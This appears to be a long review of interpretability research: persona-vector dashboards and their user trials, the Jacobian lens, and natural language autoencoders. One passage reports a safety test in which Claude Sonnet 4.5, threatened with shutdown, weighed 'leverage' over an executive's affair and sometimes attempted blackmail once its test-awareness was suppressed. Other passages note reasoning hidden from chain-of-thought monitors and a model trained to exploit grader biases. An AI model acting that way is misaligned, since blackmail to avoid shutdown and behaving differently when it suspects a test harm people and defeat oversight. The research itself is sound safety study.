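Here m₊ is the average activation when the model shows the trait, and m₋ is the average when it shows the opposite. To get both averages for empathy, the MIT team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five pairs of opposed system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt asked for "compassion and genuine care", while the opposing prompt asked for detachment and a focus on facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who had just lost a job.

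Llama answered every question under every prompt, which produced 400 answers per trait. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer showed the trait its prompt called for, and the team discarded those that did not. The first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy were poor, partly because Llama's refusals left too few usable examples, so the team generated more answers and switched to a stronger judge.

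The software averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each group. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, m₊ = (3, 1, 2) and m₋ = (1, 1, 1) give v = (2, 0, 1). To score a live conversation, the software takes the activation a at the last token of the user's message and computes:

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

If a = (1, 3, 1), then a·v is 1×2 + 3×0 + 1×1 = 3, and ‖v‖² is 2² + 0² + 1² = 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The part of a that lies along v is 0.6 times as long as v.

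The score is taken at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply, so the display can update before the user starts reading the reply. This also makes the score a forecast, which can't reflect what the model then writes.

Raw scores for different traits cover different ranges, so the team simulated conversations to find the highest and lowest score for each trait. It divides positive scores by the highest and negative scores by the lowest. If the highest empathy score were 1.5, the toy score of 0.6 would appear as 40 per cent "empathetic". A negative score appears under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

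### The Assistant Axis

Research on larger models gives some reason to track such directions over a whole conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to a chatbot's whole character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the model responded as the usual helpful assistant. The result is a line with the ordinary assistant at one end.

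In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous reply. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where it was before.

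Distance from the assistant end of the axis correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52), which corresponds to roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Position on the axis also seems to influence behaviour. When Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below a typical level along it, harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability. These results support the general approach but don't validate the six MIT vectors, which concern different traits in a smaller model.

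### Testing the scores

To check its vectors, the MIT team had Claude write system prompts that called for each trait at ten levels, with ten prompts per level. The team then compared the scores with the requested levels. At layer 11, which gave the best fit, R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, so a straight-line relationship with the requested levels explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. Three people also rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested levels by an average of about one point out of ten.

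These good results concern only the instructions. Claude wrote a level of empathy into the system prompt, the three people rated the system prompt, and the software took its reading before the model replied. Nobody measured how empathetic the replies were. A prompt that demands great empathy will also probably contain words such as "compassion", so a score could track those words and be a poor guide to an ordinary chat. TalkTuner's probes raised a similar problem.

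A second test used simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. With an assistant-like system prompt, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model sycophantic or the score did not detect it. A flat sycophancy line would therefore give a user little reassurance, although sycophancy is one of the traits that such a display would be most useful for catching.

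### What the user sees

The main chart is a "sunburst", a ring of wedges that grow longer as the scores rise. It has a wedge for each end of each trait, 12 in all, coloured green for desirable, red for potentially harmful and grey for neutral. Together, the wedges roughly outline the chatbot's current personality. Hovering over a wedge shows a definition and a percentage.

A second panel shows the history of one trait. Each turn adds a dot between the trait's two extremes, such as "honest" and "sycophantic", and a line joins the dots. Clicking an earlier dot restores the sunburst for that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that preceded the change.

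A user could easily miss a large shift because so much moves at once. After each message, the software therefore finds the trait that changed most, opens its history and adds a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" to the chat. The corresponding message, dot and wedge pulse lightly.

### The 2025 study of a static chart

The group had already tested a simpler display. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. About half of them saw a sunburst chart computed from their prompt before they chatted with the bot. The chatbot used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the chart covered eight traits with two ends each. One of the 16 ends, "toxic", never registered, which left 15 to analyse.

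Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. But their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. They misjudged how strong the traits would be, though that finding depends on how the team converted the 0–10 ratings and the vector projections to the same scale. The team acknowledges that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. Some of the scores were also unreliable. In the validation, R² was only 0.34 for hallucination and a little under 0.6 for sycophancy.

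People who saw the chart revised their prompts about as often as those who didn't, and their final chatbots had similar scores. They still rated the chart 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted their chatbots more than the others did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1). Higher trust without a better chatbot is worrying, though the rise in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups.

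At least one participant got a useful warning. They had asked for honesty in the prompt, and the chart showed that the chatbot did not prioritize it. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote.

### The 2026 trial

The larger trial tested whether a display that updates during the chat would help people judge a chatbot's behaviour. Each of the 246 participants completed two sessions. In each, they read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted its six traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted with it freely for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. One session used an obedient assistant and the other a "bold, independent AI" willing to play any character. The team varied the order of the sessions.

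Participants saw no display in the first session, which measured how well they judged the chatbots unaided. For the second, the team randomly assigned them to three groups. A control group of 81 saw only definitions of the traits, 85 people saw a static sunburst computed from the system prompt, and 80 saw the full display, which updated after every message.

The team converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the model's scores. The measure of error was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

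RMSE = √[ Σ (rating − score)² / 6 ]

The sum runs over the six traits. Someone who was off by 0.6 on every trait would have an RMSE of 0.6. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so someone who was off by 1.2 on three traits and exactly right on the other three would have an RMSE of about 0.85, although their average error is also 0.6.

In the first session, participants' error was about 0.6 to 0.7, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was slightly higher after they chatted than before. If the scores were typically about 0.5 away from zero, a person who left every slider at zero would have had a smaller error, about 0.5. Either people are very bad at judging chatbots they have just talked to, or they were judging something other than what the scores measure.

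In the second session, people with either display came closer to the scores than the control group. The team reports the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Negative values mean that the display groups had less error:

| When participants rated the traits | Score used for comparison | Either display against none (d) |
|---|---|---|
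| Before the chat | Starting score | −0.49 |
| After the chat | Average over the chat | −0.36 |
| After the chat | Final score | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Starting score | −0.34 |

The team's main measure was the comparison with the average over the chat. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 60 per cent of the time. The display helped mostly in chats with the role-playing character, which people also found harder to judge without help.

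The dynamic display did better than the static one on the main measure (d = −0.32, p = 0.037), but the difference was not significant when the team used the starting or final scores. This is fairly weak evidence that live updates help. The team recommends that replications register their hypotheses in advance, which would guard against reading too much into one favourable comparison.

The paper gives the average error in the two display groups as 0.33, which does not fit its other figures. An average of 0.33 would be about half the first-session error, a far larger improvement than a d of −0.36 suggests. The paper also presents a participant with an error of 0.53, which is above that average, as an example of low error.

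Over the study, the control group's confidence in its ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and its trust rose by 0.27. Neither rose significantly in the display groups. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence. That is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the rise in the control group's confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046).

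### Participant P224

The trial measured participants' judgements against the same internal scores that the display showed. A participant who trusted the display would therefore tend to do well even if it were wrong about the chatbot.

The paper presents one participant, P224, as a case of poor calibration. P224 had the full display and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The empathy score was negative on every turn, averaged −0.38 and fell to −0.64 on turn six, which the display highlighted. P224 glanced at it but preferred to judge the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. That rating was 1.38 above the average score, so even with perfect ratings on the other five traits, P224 would have had an RMSE of 0.56.

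P224 was probably right about the replies. The team concedes that they read as supportive "on the surface", but argues that activations can show what the text doesn't, such as a decision to humour the user at the expense of accuracy. That is possible, but the score should then predict something a reader would eventually notice, such as a dismissive reply when the user mentions a painful subject. In P224's chat, the software predicted a lack of empathy on every turn, and the team gives no example of a reply that showed it.

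This may be because the vector measures something broader than empathy. The "unempathetic" system prompts instructed Llama to concentrate on facts, so the vector may partly separate practical talk from emotional talk, even though a practical answer can be considerate. Two other participants also had negative empathy scores while asking practical questions. P229, who asked about politics and retirement savings, averaged −0.46. P146's score dropped to −0.65 after a question about a retirement account and stayed low.

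*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* suggests that such readings can depend heavily on the topic of conversation. In its study of 2,940 simulated conversations with a different model, Gemma-2-27B-it, topic explained 53 to 64 per cent of the variation in trait readings when the simulated user had no particular personality.

However, P146's experience fits the team's account better. This participant saw only the static chart, which showed the chatbot as very mildly empathetic, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live scores, which were hidden from P146, matched that impression. The empathy score may therefore capture some real coldness and also react to harmless changes of subject.

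The sign of the score is another weak point. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, found that activations in a range of language models cluster to one side of zero. The MIT formula does not correct for this. In the toy example, the average empathetic answer, (3, 1, 2), scores 1.6 and the average unempathetic one, (1, 1, 1), scores 0.6. The conversation that scored 0.6 would therefore appear as "empathetic", although its score equals that of the average unempathetic answer.

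The two averages always score exactly 1 apart, but the formula doesn't guarantee that zero falls halfway between them. In the real model, the offset could just as easily make considerate replies look unempathetic. The high R² in the validation can't rule this out, because adding the same number to every score leaves R² unchanged. A simple correction would be to subtract the midpoint between the two averages' scores. Here the midpoint is 1.1, so a score of 0.6 would become −0.5. The midpoint should come from activations at the last token of the user's message, where the software takes its live readings.

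### The team's reply

Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply have copied the answer from the display, because they had to judge the chatbot's behaviour over the whole conversation by combining readings from many turns. The history panel partly helped users of the dynamic display do this by plotting a chosen trait across all the turns so far. Judging six traits this way still takes some attention, and the result suggests that people used what the display showed.

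This result doesn't show that participants who saw the display understood the chatbot better. They could match the display's average readings and still be wrong about the chatbot if those readings were inaccurate. The rating form also asked for the "activation level" of each trait, and the display gave its readings as percentages of activation, so control participants who judged the tone of the replies were arguably answering a different question. The largest effect in the trial (d = −0.49) came before the chat, when participants had the sunburst beside the form and the correct answers were the values on the sunburst. The team regards that comparison mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

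The team warns that a dishonest provider could lower the displayed sycophancy score to make a chatbot look more truthful. The same flaw would appear in that case, because a researcher who used the altered scores as the answer key would rate the users who believed them as the best calibrated.

### Measuring behaviour independently

An independent measure would rate the replies without using the activations. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for empathy in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between experts and a language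 model, while crowdworkers were less reliable. A carefully instructed model could therefore do much of the rating.

Some of their rating schemes also separate qualities that the MIT empathy score may combine. Raters judge separately how much emotional support and how much practical advice a reply gives, and the experts agreed especially well on practical advice (0.77). Separate ratings of P224's chat could show whether the replies were cold or simply practical. Agreement was much lower on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29), so ratings of that quality would need more caution.

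The Gemma study included a check of this kind, in which text features and a separate language-model judge both supported the claim that shifts in the activations matched visible differences in the replies. Some tests don't need a judge. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, checks whether a model whose persona has drifted also breaks a simple output-format rule. For sycophancy, a researcher could have the user assert something false and record whether the chatbot agrees.

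The MIT team could run much of this analysis on the conversations it already has. Raters who had not seen the scores would judge the replies, and the team would compare their ratings with the participants' judgements. If participants with the display came closer to the raters than those without it, the display helped them understand the chatbot's behaviour. If it moved them towards the internal scores but away from the raters, it made them worse judges of the replies. The team could also use steering to test the vectors. If adding the empathy vector to Llama's activations led blind raters to judge its replies as warmer, while the amount of practical advice stayed the same, the label "empathy" would be much easier to defend.

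## The Jacobian lens and the concepts active while a model writes

The MIT display covers only the six traits its designers chose, whereas the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. It converts the activation at a token into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Anthropic developed the method, and anyone can try it on Neuronpedia, the website that also hosts attribution graphs. Visitors can chat with an open-weight model and see which words the lens ranks highest at each token.

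In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, although it first has to work out which animal the question is about. The top entry in the list of active words is "spiders", which doesn't appear in the question. Visitors can also swap one word for another inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The swap is easy to overdo in smaller models, where Lin and Chanin had to apply it at fewer layers.

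*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the paper behind the demo. The researchers' viewer has a table that shows the top-ranked word for each token at each layer. A user can pin a word and follow its rank across the table. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted to five in its reply. The table also contained "halfway" and "done", which tracked the progress of the count, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

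### Reading words from a middle layer

The logit lens, which Meta's LM Transparency Tool also uses, is the simplest method of this kind. It applies the model's final step to an earlier activation:

softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm rescales it as the model does before its output, and W_U is the matrix that converts the rescaled residual stream into one logit per vocabulary token. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction for the next token. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

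The logit lens reads an earlier layer correctly only if that layer stores information in the same way as the last one. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". At a middle layer, the model stores them in the opposite order, and later layers switch them back, so an activation of (0, 2) at the middle layer represents "spider". If we leave out the rescaling, the logit lens reads the two numbers in their final order and gives "ant" a probability of 0.88.

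Each layer of a model adds to the residual stream, so the way the model stores information changes gradually from layer to layer. The logit lens is therefore fairly accurate near the end of the model and gets worse towards the beginning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in models, cites research showing that the logit lens also favours certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

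A later method, the tuned lens, applies a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It therefore predicts the model's output well but is poor at showing the intermediate steps. On one prompt, Claude had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

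### LM-Debugger and Monitor

Interactive tools for reading and editing a model's internal states existed well before the J-lens. For a prompt given to GPT-2, LM-Debugger (2022) listed the words promoted by the MLPs' strongest additions to the residual stream at each layer. The user could switch an addition on or off and see how the prediction changed.

In 2024 the research organization Transluce released Monitor, which worked with individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all. An automated system described each neuron based on passages in which it was highly active. During a chat, Monitor looked up the active neurons and grouped those with similar descriptions. The user could then suppress a whole group.

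Transluce used its Monitor tool to examine a well-known mistake, in which a model said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor showed active groups of neurons connected with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and suppressing such neurons led the model to the right answer. The model may have mistaken the numbers for verses, since 9:11 comes after 9:8 in the Bible. But one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so these neurons may also respond to section numbers in documents, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. The suppression shows that the neurons influenced the answer, but their descriptions may be incomplete.

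The J-lens avoids the need for written descriptions because each of its directions already belongs to a word in the model's vocabulary.

### What the Jacobian measures

Gurnee and colleagues measured how a slight change to a middle-layer activation changes the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction is a Jacobian matrix. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector at position t′ changes with one number in the vector at layer ℓ and position t. For GPT-2 small, each layer's matrix would have 768 × 768, or 589,824, entries.

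Position t′ can be t itself or any later position, so the matrix also captures words the model might write further on. This is useful because the word for an active concept often doesn't come next. After "the animal that spins webs", the next token may well be "is", but "spider" could easily appear a little later.

The sensitivities differ between passages. In a sentence about legs, a slight push towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely, while in a sentence about silk it might make "web" more likely. Averaging over many passages should cancel most of these passage-specific effects and leave a general tendency to say "spider". The team averaged over positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's training data.

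The J-lens then multiplies an activation by this matrix before applying the final step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the two-word example, the matrix would learn to switch the two numbers, as the later layers do. It would turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens would give "spider" a probability of 0.88. With a real vocabulary, sorting all the scores produces the ranked list on the screen. Across typical contexts, the activation tends to make the model say the words near the top, now or later, but the model won't necessarily say them in this conversation. The scores are not forecasts of the next token, and the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting it.

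The lens's matrices are computed once for each model. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so the lens can run while the model writes. The initial computation can also be fairly small, since a lens based on only ten passages did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

To compare the three methods, the team assembled six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, and the team still considers the logit lens very useful in later layers.

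*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) provides an independent example, in which a model was prompted to think of a specific sport without naming it and wrote about a boot hitting a "sphere". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. This difference depends on the model, since in Huginn-0125, another model from the study, the logit lens did show the right word, though only weakly.

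### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A sensible word in the list could still be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by editing the activation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model's top prediction was "8".

Each word has its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. The team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone:

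h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V holds the two vectors side by side, and c holds the two amounts. If c is (3, 0.5), c_swapped is (0.5, 3). With this change at every token position, the model's top prediction became "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The team repeated the test with 50 questions that needed one unspoken step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

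Swapping intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first arrives at "spider" and then uses it to find the number. A simpler explanation is that the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer "8", so the swap edited the answer directly, but in that case both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

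The method also reproduced the earlier finding about rhymes, without a dictionary of millions of features. After a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

The swaps are good evidence that these concepts influence the model's answer, but they don't explain other parts of the computation, such as how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider" or how it looked up the number of legs.

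### Arithmetic during a copying task

In another experiment, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones, and "seven" in still later ones. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

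Across many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the model had no instruction to think about it. With the instruction, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, usually more often in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the concept also made it appear sometimes, though less often. Viewers should therefore be careful with a word that the user has just forbidden, because the prohibition may have activated it.

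The copying experiment shows only a correlation, because nobody changed "nine" to see whether "seven" changed too. A separate experiment on Opus 4.5 offers stronger evidence that the J-lens can follow a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. The team then replaced activations at different depths and found that the layers where each number appeared were also the ones that affected the computation.

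This means that an agent can do a few steps of reasoning that someone monitoring its chain of thought would not see. Writing out the steps still seems to help with longer problems. When the team suppressed the most active J-lens vectors, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly.

### The evidence for a shared workspace

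The paper makes the larger claim that these words belong to a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this information, such as an image that comes to mind, with the unconscious activity that controls posture and breathing.

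Gurnee and colleagues call the corresponding part of a model's activations the J-space. It contains every positively weighted sum of a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

If the J-space is a workspace, different parts of the model should be able to use the same entry. The team tested this by replacing the entry for "France" with one for another country, such as China, in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. The same France-to-China swap changed all three answers correctly. Across 192 trials that also included months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded 76 times, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The team could not tell whether the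 model handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Information outside the J-space should also matter less for such tasks, even though there is far more of it. To test this, the team represented each concept as a difference of average activations, much like a persona vector. They split this difference into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped each part separately. In one task, the model named an item it had just chosen, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five predictions. In the other, the model answered a question that required an unspoken step, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the top prediction.

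| What the team swapped | Naming a chosen item | Question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space had a large effect given that it made up only about 6 to 15 per cent of each concept's variation. The 28 per cent for the part outside fell to 6 per cent when the team held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space at a later layer. Most of the 28 per cent therefore seems to depend on the J-space, which makes it less of a problem for the theory.

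Routine tasks should also not depend on a workspace. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar for eight passages. The word "Spanish" was in the lens's list during all these tasks, so its presence did not show which of them used it.

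Finally, the team suppressed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step from near-perfect to almost zero, but performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely dropped.

These results are good evidence that models keep a small set of concepts in a form that many later computations can use. The comparison with the brain is looser, because in the neuroscience theory signals circulate through feedback loops, and a standard transformer has none within a single step. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who work on the theory, comment on the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They discussed the research with its senior author while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to an open review than to an independent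 test.

### Replications and objections since July

Outsiders cannot repeat the Claude experiments exactly because they lack access to Claude's activations. But Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Several groups have used them.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the lens to AI agents that give in to a majority, and reports that they still represent their original premise, a disagreement that a reader of their messages would miss. Neuronpedia's lens for Gemma came from the base model, before its training as a chatbot, so the researchers fitted a new one to the version they were testing. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public chat tool, hides mismatched lenses because their readings would be invalid. A provider that updates its model would also need to recheck its lens.

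The lens may not help equally with every model. *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI thinks before it answers*, which describes a hobby project, reports large gains over the logit lens on Llama and Qwen models but almost none on Pythia, an older family. Model size didn't explain the difference. The project was two days old and used few test cases, so this is weak evidence.

The sharpest criticism concerns consciousness. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay from July 2026, calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". It argues that experiments on language models are very hard to control and says the paper will probably never be peer reviewed. The lack of peer review is a fair concern for a long paper by a company about its own products. But the paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience,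 and its narrower claims are falsifiable. If replacing "spider" with "ant" had left the answer at "8", that would have counted against them. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, also concludes that the findings don't settle the question of experience.

### Making a story out of a word list

A viewer that shows ten words for each of 25 layers at every token displays 25,000 words for a 100-token reply. Some will look meaningful by chance, and a reader who suspects the model of something will tend to notice the words that fit that suspicion.

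One of the paper's safety tests shows that an alarming list of words can mislead. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could read a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Just before the model responded, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Someone watching live might reasonably have stopped the session. But in 180 runs on six prompts of this kind, the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. The words may have reflected options it rejected, or what the situation was about.

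Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model recognized a test. When the team suppressed a set of these words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The absence of that statement probably doesn't fully explain the blackmail, because the unaltered model also left the test unmentioned in about 52 runs and did not attempt blackmail in any of them.

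Emotional words are especially easy to over-interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think of something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the version of the model before chatbot training. The instruction alone might have caused the word to appear, so the result does not show that the model was annoyed at its own failure. The researchers offer a milder version of that interpretation but call it speculative, because they did not show that the failure caused the word to appear.

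It is better to choose the words in advance and compare the readings with those from a suitable control. The team did this with a version of the model trained to exploit biases in automated graders, like the model that recommended chocolate for soup. "Reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words for this version even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared for a comparison model without that training. The logit lens showed neither word. The J-lens is therefore promising for screening models, but these words, like the bias feature in the soup example, don't show whether the bias affected a particular answer.

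### Content the lens misses

An empty or harmless-looking list is also hard to interpret. The team had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 token positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

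The model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might work the same way if training had reinforced it often enough. The lens also reveals little in early layers. Barez and colleagues note that its readings for Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. It is unclear whether the lens fails to read the earlier layers or whether they contain nothing the model could put into words.

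Even in the middle layers, the standard lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the viewer has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues have a preliminary method for longer phrases, but a list of phrases would still not show how they relate. If "user", "lying" and "assistant" appeared together, the model might represent that the user is lying to the assistant, that the assistant is lying to the user, or that someone has merely raised the subject. Methods that describe an activation in full sentences can express these relations, but they require more computation and can include details that the activation doesn't contain.

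## Natural language autoencoders and the translation of internal states

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only a list of words. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of the line about the man who grabbed a carrot, its NLA described a humorous verse about an animal, probably leading to a joke or rhyme about a rabbit. The description also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such phrase. Much of the debate since Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 has been about how to tell accurate descriptions from invented ones.

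### Earlier ways to question an activation

Researchers had already used language models to interpret activations. Patchscopes takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model's continuation serves as the interpretation. LatentQA trains a second model to answer questions about activations, using texts for which researchers already know the answers. Activation oracles are models of the same kind, and they perform better if they are first trained to recover text from activations.

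However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 per cent. An NLA receives no specific question, and its main training needs no labelled answers.

### Training through a round trip

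The method uses three copies of one model. The first, the target, supplies an activation h. The second, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for one token would normally go. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

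Here z is the verbalizer's description of h, and R(z) is the vector the reconstructor produces from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This formula doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. To write each summary, Opus 4.5 read a passage and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The team admits that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", so some of what sounds like introspection in the descriptions may come from Opus 4.5's idea of what a model's thoughts are like.

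The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared distance from the average were typically 0.8 and the reconstruction error were 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7. Training on the summaries alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

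### How a false description can score well

In one test on a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. A description that gets the country and subject right may place the reconstructed vector close to the original, with the wrong title barely increasing the reconstruction error. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

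In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether individual claims affect the reconstruction by replacing specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims, although the full descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

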